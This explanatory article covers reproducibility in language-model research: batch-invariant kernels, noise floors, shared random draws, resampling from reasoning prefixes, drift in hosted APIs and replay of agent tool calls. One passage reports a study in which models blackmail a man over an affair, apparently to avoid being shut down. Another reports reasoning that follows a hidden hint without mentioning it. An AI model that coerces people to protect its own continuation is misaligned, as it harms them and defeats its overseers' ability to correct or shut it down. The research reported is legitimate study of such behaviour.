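One of vLLM's automated tests kept failing at random with batch invariance turned on. The test compared the text from ordinary generation with the text from *speculative decoding*, in which a small model guesses several tokens and the large model checks them together. The large model therefore processed four tokens per step instead of one, which should not have changed the text. In *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, the vLLM contributor monishver11 ran the test 20 times on A100 GPUs, and it passed every time. On L4s, which are smaller GPUs, the texts sometimes diverged, in one case at token 32 and in another at token 81.

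The software had two faults. The matrix multiplication that produces the logits had never used a batch-invariant kernel. After monishver11 fixed that, the test still failed, because compiling the network replaced the batch-invariant normalisation with a kernel the compiler had generated. The project's main batch-invariance tests missed this because they ran the network uncompiled on L4 GPUs. Researchers who insert code to read or change activations often run networks uncompiled too, so a test result from one mode may not hold in the other.

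*Batch-invariance* (Yang, In and Zhang, 2025) tested the first version of vLLM's code on two consumer graphics cards. The students sent 1,000 identical requests at once, allowing answers of 400 or 500 tokens, and got between 2 and 632 different texts across three Qwen3 models and three prompts. The official feature didn't support these cards at the time, so the results don't show that it fails on supported hardware. But they do support the students' complaint that contributors had relied on tests that were too easy, because longer answers and larger samples revealed more variation.

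### Correcting the text afterwards

*LLM-42* describes a way to get repeatable text without making every kernel batch-invariant. The system generates tokens with ordinary fast kernels, then recomputes the last 32 to 64 in a checking pass with a fixed shape. If the two disagree, it keeps the tokens before the disagreement, takes the next one from the checking pass and continues from there. It also replaces the vectors stored for attention with those from the checking pass, because small differences in the stored vectors could change a later token even when all earlier tokens matched.

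More than half of requests needed no correction. When every request had to be repeatable, the system recomputed 11% of tokens on the worst workload and less than 3% on the others. Requests that don't need to be repeatable skip the check, whereas SGLang's deterministic mode slows down every request in the batch. When one request in eleven had to be repeatable, throughput was 911 tokens per second, compared with 415 in SGLang's deterministic mode and 931 with no guarantee of repeatability. A researcher who wants repeatable activations as well as repeatable text would have to record the activations during the checking pass, because the fast pass still varies between runs.

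### Identical numbers on different processors

Of these methods, only 32-bit arithmetic does much to reduce differences between types of GPU. A batch-invariant kernel can still add numbers in a different order on an A100 than on an H100. One common rule splits a sum into a number of parts that depends on how many cores the chip has. Cooper and colleagues found that, for the same matrix multiplication, this rule gave 2 parts on an A100, 8 on an L40S and 16 on an H100.

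Cooper and colleagues' system, *ReproFuse*, uses only a chip's general-purpose circuits, which follow a published standard for every multiplication and addition. They are slower than the specialised matrix-multiplication circuits, but rounding in the specialised circuits varies between chip generations. ReproFuse splits each sum according to the sizes of the matrices alone and always combines the parts in the same order. Like LayerCast, it stores weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32, but it converts them inside the kernel, so the chip moves half as much data. It ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

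With ReproFuse, the matrix multiplications gave identical bits on all three types of GPU. Across three models and four benchmarks, only one problem produced different texts on at least two of the GPUs. The cause was the attention kernel on the H100, which ReproFuse doesn't replace. In BF16, between 31% and 100% of problems produced different texts, and with LayerCast at most 0.51% did.

The logits could differ between GPUs even when the text matched. The gap between the top two logits was identical on the A100 and the L40S at 98.4% of token positions, but at only 9.6% when either was compared with the H100. The differences from the H100 were tiny, but an experimenter who needs exact reruns should still run both halves of a comparison on the same type of GPU.

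### Measuring the noise floor

Instead of trusting the settings, an experimenter can measure how much the outcome varies when nothing has been done to the network. The steps are:

1. Run the unmodified case at least 20 times under exactly the conditions planned for the experiment, and record the outcome measure, such as the logit difference, to full precision.
2. Run it again in batches of different sizes, with long and short neighbours and in different places in the batch. Include every type of GPU that the experiment will use.
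3. Take the largest difference between any two of these runs. This is the *noise floor*.
4. Compare it with the effect of the intervention.

The unmodified runs should go through the same code as the modified ones, with the intervention in place but set to change nothing. Otherwise the test could miss a difference between compiled and uncompiled kernels.

Suppose the noise floor is 0.02 and replacing one activation (a *patch*) moves the logit difference by 2.0. The effect is then between 1.98 and 2.02, so making the run repeat exactly would barely improve the estimate. If the patch moves the logit difference by only 0.03, the effect could be from 0.01 to 0.05. Even its sign is slightly uncertain, because the 20 or 30 runs used to measure the noise floor may not have included the largest noise.

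The experimenter could then fix the batch and repeat the test. If every unmodified run now gives the same bits, noise between runs can't explain the 0.03, but a rounding error that repeats exactly still could. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so if the software stores logits of that size in BF16, their difference can only change in steps of 0.125. An effect of 0.03 would either vanish or look about four times too large, and the result would be the same every time. For effects this small, both runs should use FP32 and the same batch.

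Averaging over many prompts helps if the noise is as likely to raise the outcome as to lower it. It may not help if all the treated runs used larger batches than the untreated ones, because the difference in batch size could then shift many of the results in the same direction.

### Why a long answer needs more exactness

In a single forward pass, noise of 0.02 in the logit difference changes the measured result by 0.02. During generation, the same noise usually doesn't change which token is chosen, but it can when the top two tokens are nearly tied, and one different token can change the rest of the answer.

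Cooper and colleagues give a formula for the risk. If each token has a probability p of flipping, the chance that an answer of L tokens diverges somewhere is

1 - (1 - p)^L

For small amounts of noise, they found that the share of tokens close enough to a tie to flip was proportional to the noise, at between 6% and 17% per unit of logit difference. At a round figure of 10%, noise of 0.02 leaves about 0.2% of tokens close enough to flip. Half the time the noise widens the gap instead of closing it, so the chance p that a token flips is about 0.1%. An answer of 100 tokens then has about a 10% chance of diverging, and one of 1,000 tokens has a 63% chance.

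Reducing the noise to 0.00002, roughly what LayerCast achieves, lowers the risk for 1,000 tokens to about 0.1%. Because the risk is proportional to the noise, extra precision reduces the chance of a flip but cannot eliminate it unless the numbers are identical. These percentages are approximate because the formula treats tokens as independent, and its predictions were typically about 1.5 times the divergence that Cooper and colleagues measured.

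An experimenter can often avoid the problem by generating the answer once, saving its tokens and feeding them to both the treated and the untreated network. Noise then can't make the two texts diverge, and the outcome at each token is again a number with a measurable noise floor. This method shows how the intervention changes the model's scores on a given text, but not what the treated model would have written by itself.

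## Holding the random draws fixed when a model samples its text

People mostly use language models with sampling turned on, and some behaviour appears only then. An experimenter who studies sampled text has to give the treated and untreated runs the same random draws, r, as well as the same prompt, weights and arithmetic.

At temperature T, the program divides every logit by T, applies the softmax and draws a token with the resulting probabilities. Suppose "Paris" and "Rome" are the only candidates and the logit for "Paris" is 2 higher. "Paris" then has a probability of 98% at temperature 0.5, 88% at temperature 1 and 73% at temperature 2. Many programs also discard unlikely tokens before drawing, keeping either the k most probable (*top-k*) or the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p (*top-p*).

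The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, which computes a sequence of random-looking numbers from a starting value, the *seed*. The same seed always gives the same sequence. Hydari and Iqbal compare this to a computer simulation of a chance process. We can describe the simulation with probabilities, but its inputs and the generator's state together determine the result of each run.

### Why the same seed is not enough

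A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers, but not which token each number helps to choose. Suppose a model has written 200 tokens, and an experimenter changes token 10 and lets the model rewrite the rest. Restarting the generator from the same seed would use the first random number for token 11, but the original run used the eleventh number for that token. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) avoid this mismatch by saving the generator's state at every step. This requires storing only 16 integers per token in PyTorch, and the rerun can then recreate the original draws from token 11 onward.

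Matching the draws by position works less well when the intervention changes the length of the text. If the treated run writes "the old ship" and the untreated run writes "the ship", every later word in the treated run moves one place along and gets the draws that the untreated run used for the next word. Both runs still use the same random numbers, but these no longer make the same words more likely at the same point in the sentence.

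### What shared draws save

Let Y1 be the outcome of a treated run and Y0 the outcome of an untreated one. The variance of their difference is

Var(Y1 - Y0) = Var(Y1) + Var(Y0) - 2Cov(Y1, Y0)

The covariance, Cov(Y1, Y0), is positive if the two outcomes tend to be high together and low together. If each run uses separate draws, the covariance is zero for a given prompt. Shared draws usually make it positive, so the difference between the outcomes varies less and the experimenter needs fewer runs.

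Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question 60% of the time, and 70% of the time after an intervention. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the variances are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. With separate draws, the variance of the difference is their sum, 0.45. In the best case for shared draws, every set of draws that gives "yes" without the intervention also gives "yes" with it. Both outcomes are then 1 in 60% of pairs, so the covariance is 0.6 - 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.18 and the variance of the difference falls to 0.45 - 2 × 0.18 = 0.09. Estimating the effect with a standard error of 2 percentage points therefore takes 1,125 pairs of runs with separate draws but only 225 with shared ones.

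People who run simulations call this method *common random numbers*. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) describes it as a standard way to reduce variance. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare different models. Comparing two Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion weights, on multiple-choice computer science questions took 40% fewer samples with shared draws for the same error. The saving reached 75% for more similar models, such as a model and a compressed copy of itself, and vanished for very different ones. Intervening on one component changes a model less than replacing the whole model with another, so shared draws should help there too, at least until the texts diverge.

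Sampling is unnecessary when the answer is one token, because the network outputs the probabilities directly and the experimenter can subtract one from the other.

### Adding stored random numbers to the logits

One way for a program to draw a token is the *Gumbel-max* method. It generates a separate random number for every candidate token, adds it to the token's scaled logit and picks the token with the highest total. Each random number comes from the Gumbel distribution, and the program computes it as -ln(-ln(u)), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. This method picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. All the randomness is in the added numbers, which the program can store and reuse after an intervention.

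In the table, an intervention raises token A's probability from 60% to 70% and lowers token B's from 40% to 30%.

| | Token A | Token B | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored random number | 0.20 | 0.90 | |
| Scaled logit before | 0.41 | 0 | |
| Total before | 0.61 | 0.90 | B |
| Scaled logit after | 0.85 | 0 | |
| Total after | 1.05 | 0.90 | A |

With these stored numbers, the intervention changes the choice from B to A. It cannot change A to B, because it raises only A's total. The choice switches when B's random number exceeds A's by between 0.41 and 0.85, which happens 10% of the time. This is the best case from the "yes" and "no" calculation.

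Chatzi and colleagues use the same probabilities to illustrate *counterfactual stability*. A sampler has this property if it switches from the chosen token to another only when the intervention multiplies the other token's probability by a larger factor than the chosen token's.

They tried the method on a story by Llama 3 8B-Instruct about a Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure island and ends up alone. They renamed the captain Maeve in the first sentence and had the model rewrite the rest. With new draws, the story changed within a few words. With the original draws, the next sentence and the start of the one after it stayed the same. The story then changed, and Maeve wished for the return of a lost lover and got her wish. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of her ship changed only the last few words of the story. Across 4,000 edited answers from two models, rewrites that reused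 the original draws were consistently closer to the original text than those made with new draws.

The same team had the model invent census records and kept 114 of them. Men and women in these records had the same median income. When the team changed a person's sex and reused the same random draws, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell and most women's stayed the same or rose, which a comparison of the two medians would not have shown.

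Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, changed the model instead of the text, and worked with text whose random draws nobody had saved. At each position in the text, their method randomly picks a total (logit plus random number) for every possible token, with the highest total going to the token that appeared. Subtracting the logits leaves one set of random numbers that could have produced the text. Many other sets could have produced it too, so repeating the procedure gives a range of texts the changed model might have written.

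One of their tests used a version of GPT2-XL whose weights they had edited to place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. The team took 500 continuations of Wikipedia sentences unrelated to the Louvre and regenerated them with the edited model. A perfectly targeted edit would have left the texts unchanged, but they differed by 10 to 15% on a standard measure of changes to text. This measure can exaggerate side effects, since one changed token can redirect everything after it. The team's other interventions, including steering activations and training the model to follow instructions, were less precise. When the team regenerated 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris, the edit often failed, and 45.4% of the new sentences still mentioned Paris.

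### Another sampler gives another answer

Like Gumbel-max, *inverse transform sampling* turns random numbers into tokens with the right probabilities. It lines the tokens up in a fixed order and gives each a stretch of the range from 0 to 1 equal in length to its probability. It then draws a single random number and picks the token whose stretch contains it.

Suppose an intervention changes the probabilities of three tokens as follows.

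| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| After | 10% | 45% | 45% |

The untreated run chose B. What the treated run would have chosen with the same draw depends on the sampling method. Under Gumbel-max it would always choose B, because B's probability grew by the largest factor. With inverse transform sampling in the order A, B, C, the random number must have been between 0.5 and 0.7. After the intervention B covers 0.1 to 0.55, so the choice stays B a quarter of the time and becomes C otherwise. In the order B, A, C, the choice always stays B.

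All three procedures give any particular token the same probability, both with and without the intervention, so counting outputs can't show which procedure is right for answering the question. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this and defend Gumbel-max with a theorem. If a sampler adds an independent random number from one common distribution to each logit and takes the largest total, then with more than two tokens only the Gumbel distribution gives softmax probabilities. But the theorem assumes that form of sampler, which the team borrowed from a 1927 model of human choice. Samplers other than Gumbel-max also satisfy counterfactual stability. Chatzi and colleagues report an objection from Martin Haugh and Raghav Singal, who argue that stability needs to be justified in each application and sometimes permits answers it was supposed to rule out. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model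 Agents* (2025) points out that Gumbel-max always makes the originally observed token more probable than a new draw would, which may be unwanted if that token no longer suits the changed text.

For an experimenter who runs the model, the choice is partly a matter of fact, because the program contains a particular sampler. Corvelo Benz and colleagues note that PyTorch's default sampler works like Gumbel-max. Anyone with the program can check whether it would have written a given sentence with these saved draws. A claim that the model would have written that sentence depends on the sampler as well as the weights, since another program could run the same weights with a different sampler. If the text came from a service whose sampler is unknown to outsiders, there is no single answer to test.

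Average effects don't depend on how the sampler pairs the runs, but counts of individual changes do. In the "yes" and "no" example, the average effect is always 10 percentage points. With the stable shared draws, 10% of pairs change from "no" to "yes" and none change back. With separate draws, 28% appear to change to "yes" and 18% to "no". Rankings of models can also depend on the pairing. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models, in which the model that wins least often on average against the other two under separate draws wins most often under shared draws.

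Mahale found a different problem in a small artificial chain of decisions. One step retrieves a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. A later step copies that number 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise, and the outcome is the average of the two numbers. Another step, before the retrieval, does nothing. Suppose both numbers are 1 on some run, so the outcome is 1. Redrawing the idle step and everything after it gives an average outcome of 0.5, so the idle step appears to have an effect of -0.5, the same as the retrieval step's. If the later draws stay fixed, the idle step's effect is 0 and the retrieval step's is still -0.5.

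However, on the one run in ten where the later step reverses the number, the two numbers always add up to 1, so changing the retrieved number leaves the outcome at 0.5. The retrieval step's measured effect is therefore also exactly 0. A zero from a single run doesn't prove that a step is idle, even when the random draws are perfectly controlled.

The idle step's false effect of -0.5 comes from comparing one outcome with an average. If the experimenter redraws the later steps on both sides and compares two averages, the idle step has no effect. Changing the retrieved 1 to a new random number then lowers the average from 0.95 to 0.5.

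### Resampling many continuations from a shared prefix

Studies of reasoning models often compare averages in this way. They generate many continuations from the same opening text and see how the answers change when that opening includes one more sentence. This method requires no saved draws and no assumption about the sampler.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) took ten difficult mathematics problems that a DeepSeek model with 14 billion weights solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They saved one correct and one incorrect solution to each, averaging 144 sentences. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote a new sentence in its place. They discarded replacements that meant much the same as the original. They measured a sentence's importance by the *KL divergence* between the distributions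 of final answers in the two sets. KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

Sentences that set out a plan, or expressed doubt and went back over earlier work, mattered more than calculations. An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer. By that measure calculations mattered most, probably because a plan doesn't affect the forced answer until the model has carried it out. In one solution, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until sentence 13 proposed converting the number to decimal first. Continuations that began after that sentence reached the right answer, 19, much more often, but the older method didn't detect the sentence's importance.

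A hundred continuations give only a rough estimate for one sentence. If about half the answers are correct, the difference between two sets of 100 has a standard error of 7 percentage points. A change of less than about 14 points could easily be chance, and among 144 sentences, chance would also produce a few larger changes. The comparison between types of sentence is more reliable, though it uses only 20 solutions.

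Removing a sentence may also have little effect because the model writes the same idea again later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resampled repeatedly until the idea stayed out of the whole text, and called the number of attempts its *resilience*. They studied a test scenario in which four models sometimes blackmail a man over an affair, apparently to avoid being shut down. For each model, they took 20 reasoning texts that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence. When they removed only the original sentence, every type of sentence seemed about equally important. When they kept the idea out of the whole text, planning sentences seemed more important than the other types. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the outcome (a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). This is good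 evidence that writing those statements didn't drive the blackmail, but the network could still have represented a similar goal internally.

The effect of a replacement sentence also depends on its source. In the same scenario, handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had little effect on how often it happened. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. Yet the two kinds were almost equally likely to change the plan in the text immediately afterward, at 65% and 67%. The difference may therefore have arisen later, if the models returned to their original plan more often after a handwritten sentence.

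Macar and colleagues also moved sentences between prompts. They gave a model questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's wrong answer, and saved reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then placed the first few sentences of that reasoning after the same question without the hint and generated 100 continuations. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, so the hint seems to have influenced many small choices in the reasoning.

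Later studies have used similar designs. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints directly into the reasoning of three models and generated 100 answers for each combination of question, model and condition, 45,000 in all. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) compared continuing from part of a solution with starting again, using the same total number of tokens for each. Only 1 of 178 cases showed an advantage from continuing that a fresh start couldn't match. A sentence can therefore change where a text leads even if continuing from it works no better than using the same computation for another attempt.

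### Whether to remove the randomness

*Stochastic CHAOS* argues against making language models deterministic, because a model defines a distribution over answers and a single greedy answer shows little of it. The paper reports that tests with one greedy answer per prompt underestimated what models could do and how easily they failed when the prompt was reworded. Abilities that clearly emerged in larger models under sampling did not appear in the greedy scores. Methods that sample several solutions and take a vote lost accuracy when decoding was deterministic, and rare dangerous answers showed up only in repeated samples.

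If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt 1% of the time, a greedy run will usually not show it. A hundred independent samples have a 63% chance of including at least one harmful answer, and 300 have a 95% chance.

These results are a strong argument against judging a model by one greedy answer. The paper treats exact reruns together with that practice, but the results are not an argument against exact reruns. Batch-invariant kernels remove rounding noise without changing how the model samples, so a researcher can draw 300 different answers and still reproduce each one from its saved draws. The paper itself describes bit-for-bit repeatability as extremely valuable for debugging and some scientific audits.

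A matched comparison needs controlled random draws, because otherwise a difference between two sampled texts could be due to chance alone. An experimenter can still see the range of behaviour by picking many seeds at random and using each for one treated and one untreated run. Each pair then differs only in the intervention and its consequences.

The best design depends on the question.

| Question | Design |
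|---|---|
| How does an intervention change the next-token probabilities on a given text? | Feed both networks the same saved tokens and compare the logits, without sampling |
| How does it change an average or a rate? | Use many seeds, each for one treated and one untreated run |
| What would this particular text have been? | Reuse the saved draws for every token, and name the sampler |
| Did this sentence affect the final answer? | Generate many continuations from just before and just after it |
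| How often does the model do something rare? | Generate many independent samples, with no pairing |

Shared draws are most fragile in the third row, where rounding noise alone can change a token and therefore the text that follows. Mahale found that runs with shared draws agreed far less often when the sampler first sorted the tokens by probability, because the intervention could then change their order.

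## Rerunning closed models and agents that act in a changing world

Researchers can make a run repeat exactly only if they control the computer it runs on. Most of the strongest models are *closed*, which means the developer keeps the weights and outsiders reach the model through an *API*, an interface that takes in a prompt and returns text. Outsiders cannot change an activation in such a model. They can change the prompt, or something else the model reads during the run, and compare two runs, but they can't see most of the other conditions in either run.

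### What the user cannot see or fix

| Argument | What the user chooses | What the company chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Input, x | The messages in the request | Hidden instructions placed before them |
| Weights, w | A model name | The weights behind that name, and whether to compress them |
| Random draws, r | Sometimes a temperature or a seed | The sampler and the state of its generator |
| Arithmetic, a | Almost nothing | The servers, number format, kernels and batch |

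The company's *router* decides which servers process a request and can send different requests to different versions of a model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists reasons a company might change this setup without notice. It might install faster software, respond to a new trick for getting harmful answers, or switch to a smaller or compressed model at busy times. Some of these changes are only possibilities, but a model's hidden instructions are known to have changed. On three occasions in 2025, users of the social network X got a version of the model Grok with altered instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of these changes and a bad update for the other.

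### Seeds, temperatures and version names

OpenAI used to offer two features to help users repeat a response: a seed and a *system fingerprint*, a code for the configuration of the servers. If the fingerprint differed between two responses, the configuration had changed. OpenAI expected to update the numerical configuration a few times a year. It wrote that outputs would mostly be identical when the seed, settings and fingerprint all matched, but Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, called some variation "not uncommon" even then. In Microsoft's example, two stories generated with a seed of 42 both describe a tiny point of light suddenly appearing, then diverge.

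OpenAI's older guide, *Advanced usage*, still recommends the seed and fingerprint for "(mostly) deterministic" outputs. But OpenAI's current reference, *Create chat completion*, marks both as deprecated, so new experiments shouldn't rely on them.

Users also have less control over sampling with the newest models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, requests must leave out the temperature, top-p and token probabilities whenever the model reasons before answering. Users can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

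Anthropic's models have changed in the same way. An older Anthropic reference allowed a temperature of 0 but warned that results would not be fully deterministic. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells users to omit temperature, top-p and top-k. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, the temperature for the earlier Claude Fable 5 must be 1 or unset, and top-p must be at least 0.99. Researchers therefore cannot use greedy decoding, and when they send the same prompt twice, they are always comparing two samples.

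Claude Fable 5.2 also rejects requests that supply the opening words of its answer, so researchers can't resample from the middle of a saved solution the way Bogdan and colleagues did.

LangChain, which makes a library for building applications on language models, says that Google's model service makes a best effort to return identical output when a seed is reused, but doesn't guarantee it. If the user doesn't set a seed, the service picks one at random.

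A precise model name offers more stability than any of these settings. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises that each name refers to one fixed set of weights, even if the name contains no date. For models before Claude 4.6, however, shorter names point to the latest dated version, so researchers need the full name to fix the version. The promise does not cover the router, the safety classifiers or the sampling code, and Anthropic says updates to these are the most likely cause if a stable model starts to behave differently.

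OpenAI gave many earlier models dated names, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists only one fixed version, under the undated name gpt-6-astra. A paper on that model should therefore give the dates of its runs as well as the name.

### Evidence that hosted models change

The best-known report of drift is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023). They asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that a change in behaviour is not a loss of ability. All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that switched from always guessing "prime" to always guessing "not prime" would have fallen from 100% to 0. They tested the models on composite numbers and found that the models were mostly guessing and that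 the usual guess had changed. A revised version of the paper added 500 composite numbers, and with these included, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%.

Chauvin and colleagues point out that these were openly different versions of GPT-4. The comparison was evidence that updates can change behaviour a lot, but not that a company had changed a model while keeping its name.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) tested that more directly in *Model Equality Testing*. They compared answers from companies that host Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had published. They checked whether answers from the two sources differed more from each other than answers from the same source did, counting the positions at which two texts have different characters. In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 services failed the test. Failing doesn't prove that a company swapped in a cheaper model, since compressed weights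 or a software fault can also change the distribution of answers.

Faults can affect some users and not others. In September 2025, Anthropic published an account of three infrastructure bugs that had made Claude's answers worse for several weeks. One bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer prompts, affecting 16% of that model's requests in the worst hour. Later requests from the same user tended to go to the same wrong servers. Two laboratories using the same model in the same week could therefore have got consistently different results.

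Chauvin and colleagues found a very cheap way to watch for changes. They send the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output, together with the natural logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These numbers vary from one request to the next, partly because of the batch, so checking whether they are equal would raise constant false alarms. The researchers instead average each token's log probability over one set of requests, do the same for a later set, and compute

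S = (1/n) × (|a1 - b1| + |a2 - b2| + ... + |an - bn|)

Here n is the number of tokens, and a and b are the earlier and later averages. If one token's average moves from -0.5 to -0.7 and another's from -1.5 to -1.2, then S = (0.2 + 0.3)/2 = 0.25. To see whether a value of S could be due to chance, the team shuffles the requests between the two sets many times and counts how often this gives a larger S.

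They tested this on 290 altered copies of five open models, and it could detect a single step of further training. On average, an altered copy scored higher than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time, compared with 87.8% for a test using algebra questions and 67% for Gao's method. The uncertainty ranges for the first two overlap, so the lower cost is the clearer advantage. Hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for Gao's method.

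The team then monitored 189 *endpoints* (each a particular model at a particular company) every hour for more than four months. The table shows the total monitoring time across each company's endpoints.

| Company | Suspected changes | Changes per year | Years watched | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 14 |
| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 18 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 4 |
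| Crusoe | 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 4 |
| Nebius | 7 | 0.9 | 8.2 | 36 |
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 13.0 | 71 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 8 |
| Deepseek | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Total | 37 | 0.86 | 42.8 | 189 |

If changes happen at random at the average rate, a three-month experiment has about a 19% chance of being interrupted by at least one. The chance is 42% at Fireworks' rate.

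The true rates are probably higher, because the team counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of 2.7. The team found no changes in the OpenAI endpoints they watched, which rules out big jumps there but not the small changes that the method caught in the laboratory.

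Nobody has confirmed what the 37 changes were. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. In one case at Chutes, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which suggests a small change to the tokenizer. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with open weights, so using an open model through someone else's API doesn't guarantee stability. This doesn't show that open models change more often than closed ones, because most of the endpoints belonged to companies that host open models.

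In one test, only 23% of the endpoints reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to look for changes in a model using only the text it returns. But the method requires the user to set the temperature, so it can't be used on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which don't allow this.

### When a company retires a model

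Even a model that never changes eventually becomes unavailable. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but preview models may get as little as two weeks. GPT-5 and o3 are due to shut down on December 11, 2026, and the remaining versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. Anthropic gave developers two months' notice that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026, according to its *Model deprecations* page.

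The dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers shows how retiring a model limits checks on a published result. OpenAI set March 26, 2026 as the shutdown date for the March 2023 version and October 23, 2026 for the June 2023 version. After a shutdown, readers can still check the calculations from saved answers, but they can't try a different wording, add a control the original team omitted, or ask 500 new questions. If they repeat the experiment on a newer model and get a different result, they can't tell whether the original finding was wrong or the models differ.

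Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for "ongoing and comparative studies". It has committed to keeping the weights and hopes to make past models available again at some point. Its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, about a model retired in January 2026, also lists limits on research among the drawbacks of retiring models. OpenAI may let some customers pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown date. Until companies reopen access more widely, only they can rerun most experiments on their retired models, whereas anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep using them indefinitely.

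### The same agent in a different world

An *agent* is a program that lets a language model act through tools, such as a web search or a database. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's next input. Hydari and Iqbal describe this as a loop in which each observation depends on the agent's action and the state of the environment at that moment. Even a model that repeats bit for bit on the same input will behave differently if a tool returns something new.

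Suppose a shop gives refunds within 30 days of an order. On December 5, a customer asks for a refund on an order placed on November 6. An agent looks up the order, finds that it is 29 days old and grants the refund. A researcher reruns the agent on December 7 with the same model and the same message, but the order is now 31 days old, so the agent refuses. If the researcher had also reworded the agent's instructions between the two runs, they might have wrongly attributed the refusal to the rewording.

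Clocks are only one source of such differences. Web pages change, other people edit files, and a slow server can cause a timeout that changes what the agent does next. The program around the model may also build a different input from the same request, because the agent's memory has grown or a search of the company's documents returned a different page. Hydari and Iqbal note that the researcher has not repeated the model call if its input has changed.

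### Recording tool responses and replaying them

Hydari and Iqbal's remedies include saving the tools' outputs and replaying them. During the original run, the program records every input to the model and every tool call, with its arguments, response, time and any error. During the rerun, it intercepts each tool call and, if the call matches the recorded one, returns the saved response. The agent then gets the same response as before, even if the world has since changed.

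The researcher should first replay the run with no treatment. If the model repeats exactly, the whole run should too, and any difference means the recording is missing something, perhaps the date or the order in which two tools responded. With a closed model, the replay may diverge even if the recording is complete, because the sampling and arithmetic still vary.

The recording is no longer enough once the agent does something it didn't do in the original run. In the refund example, suppose the researcher removes a sentence telling the agent to be generous. In the original run, the agent looked up the order, read the refund policy and issued the refund. Now it looks up the order and reads the policy, but then searches for the customer's earlier refunds. The recording has no response to that search. The saved reply to the refund request wouldn't answer it, and if the researcher returned that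 reply anyway, they could learn nothing from the agent's later behaviour.

| What to do at the first new call | What it allows | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and compare the two actions | A matched comparison up to that point | No final outcome |
| Restore a copy of the database and files | The run can continue with any call the copy can answer | Live websites and people are hard to copy |
| Invent a response, by hand or with another model | The run can continue | The outcome may depend on the invention |
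| Use the real tool | The run can continue | The world may have changed, and the action has real effects |

Sometimes a call matches the recording but its saved response is out of date. If the new agent issues a refund that the original didn't, a later check of the customer's balance should return a different number, even though the request is identical. A new call that only reads information doesn't cause this problem, so the saved responses to later calls can still be right.

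Long runs rarely match the original to the end. If each call has a 5% chance of differing, only 36% of runs with 20 calls will match throughout. Keeping only those runs would bias the result, because they are the ones the treatment affected least. For studying final outcomes, it is therefore usually better to restore a copy of the environment before every run than to use a recording. The copy can respond to calls that the original run didn't make, and any difference in what the tools return then results from what the agent did.

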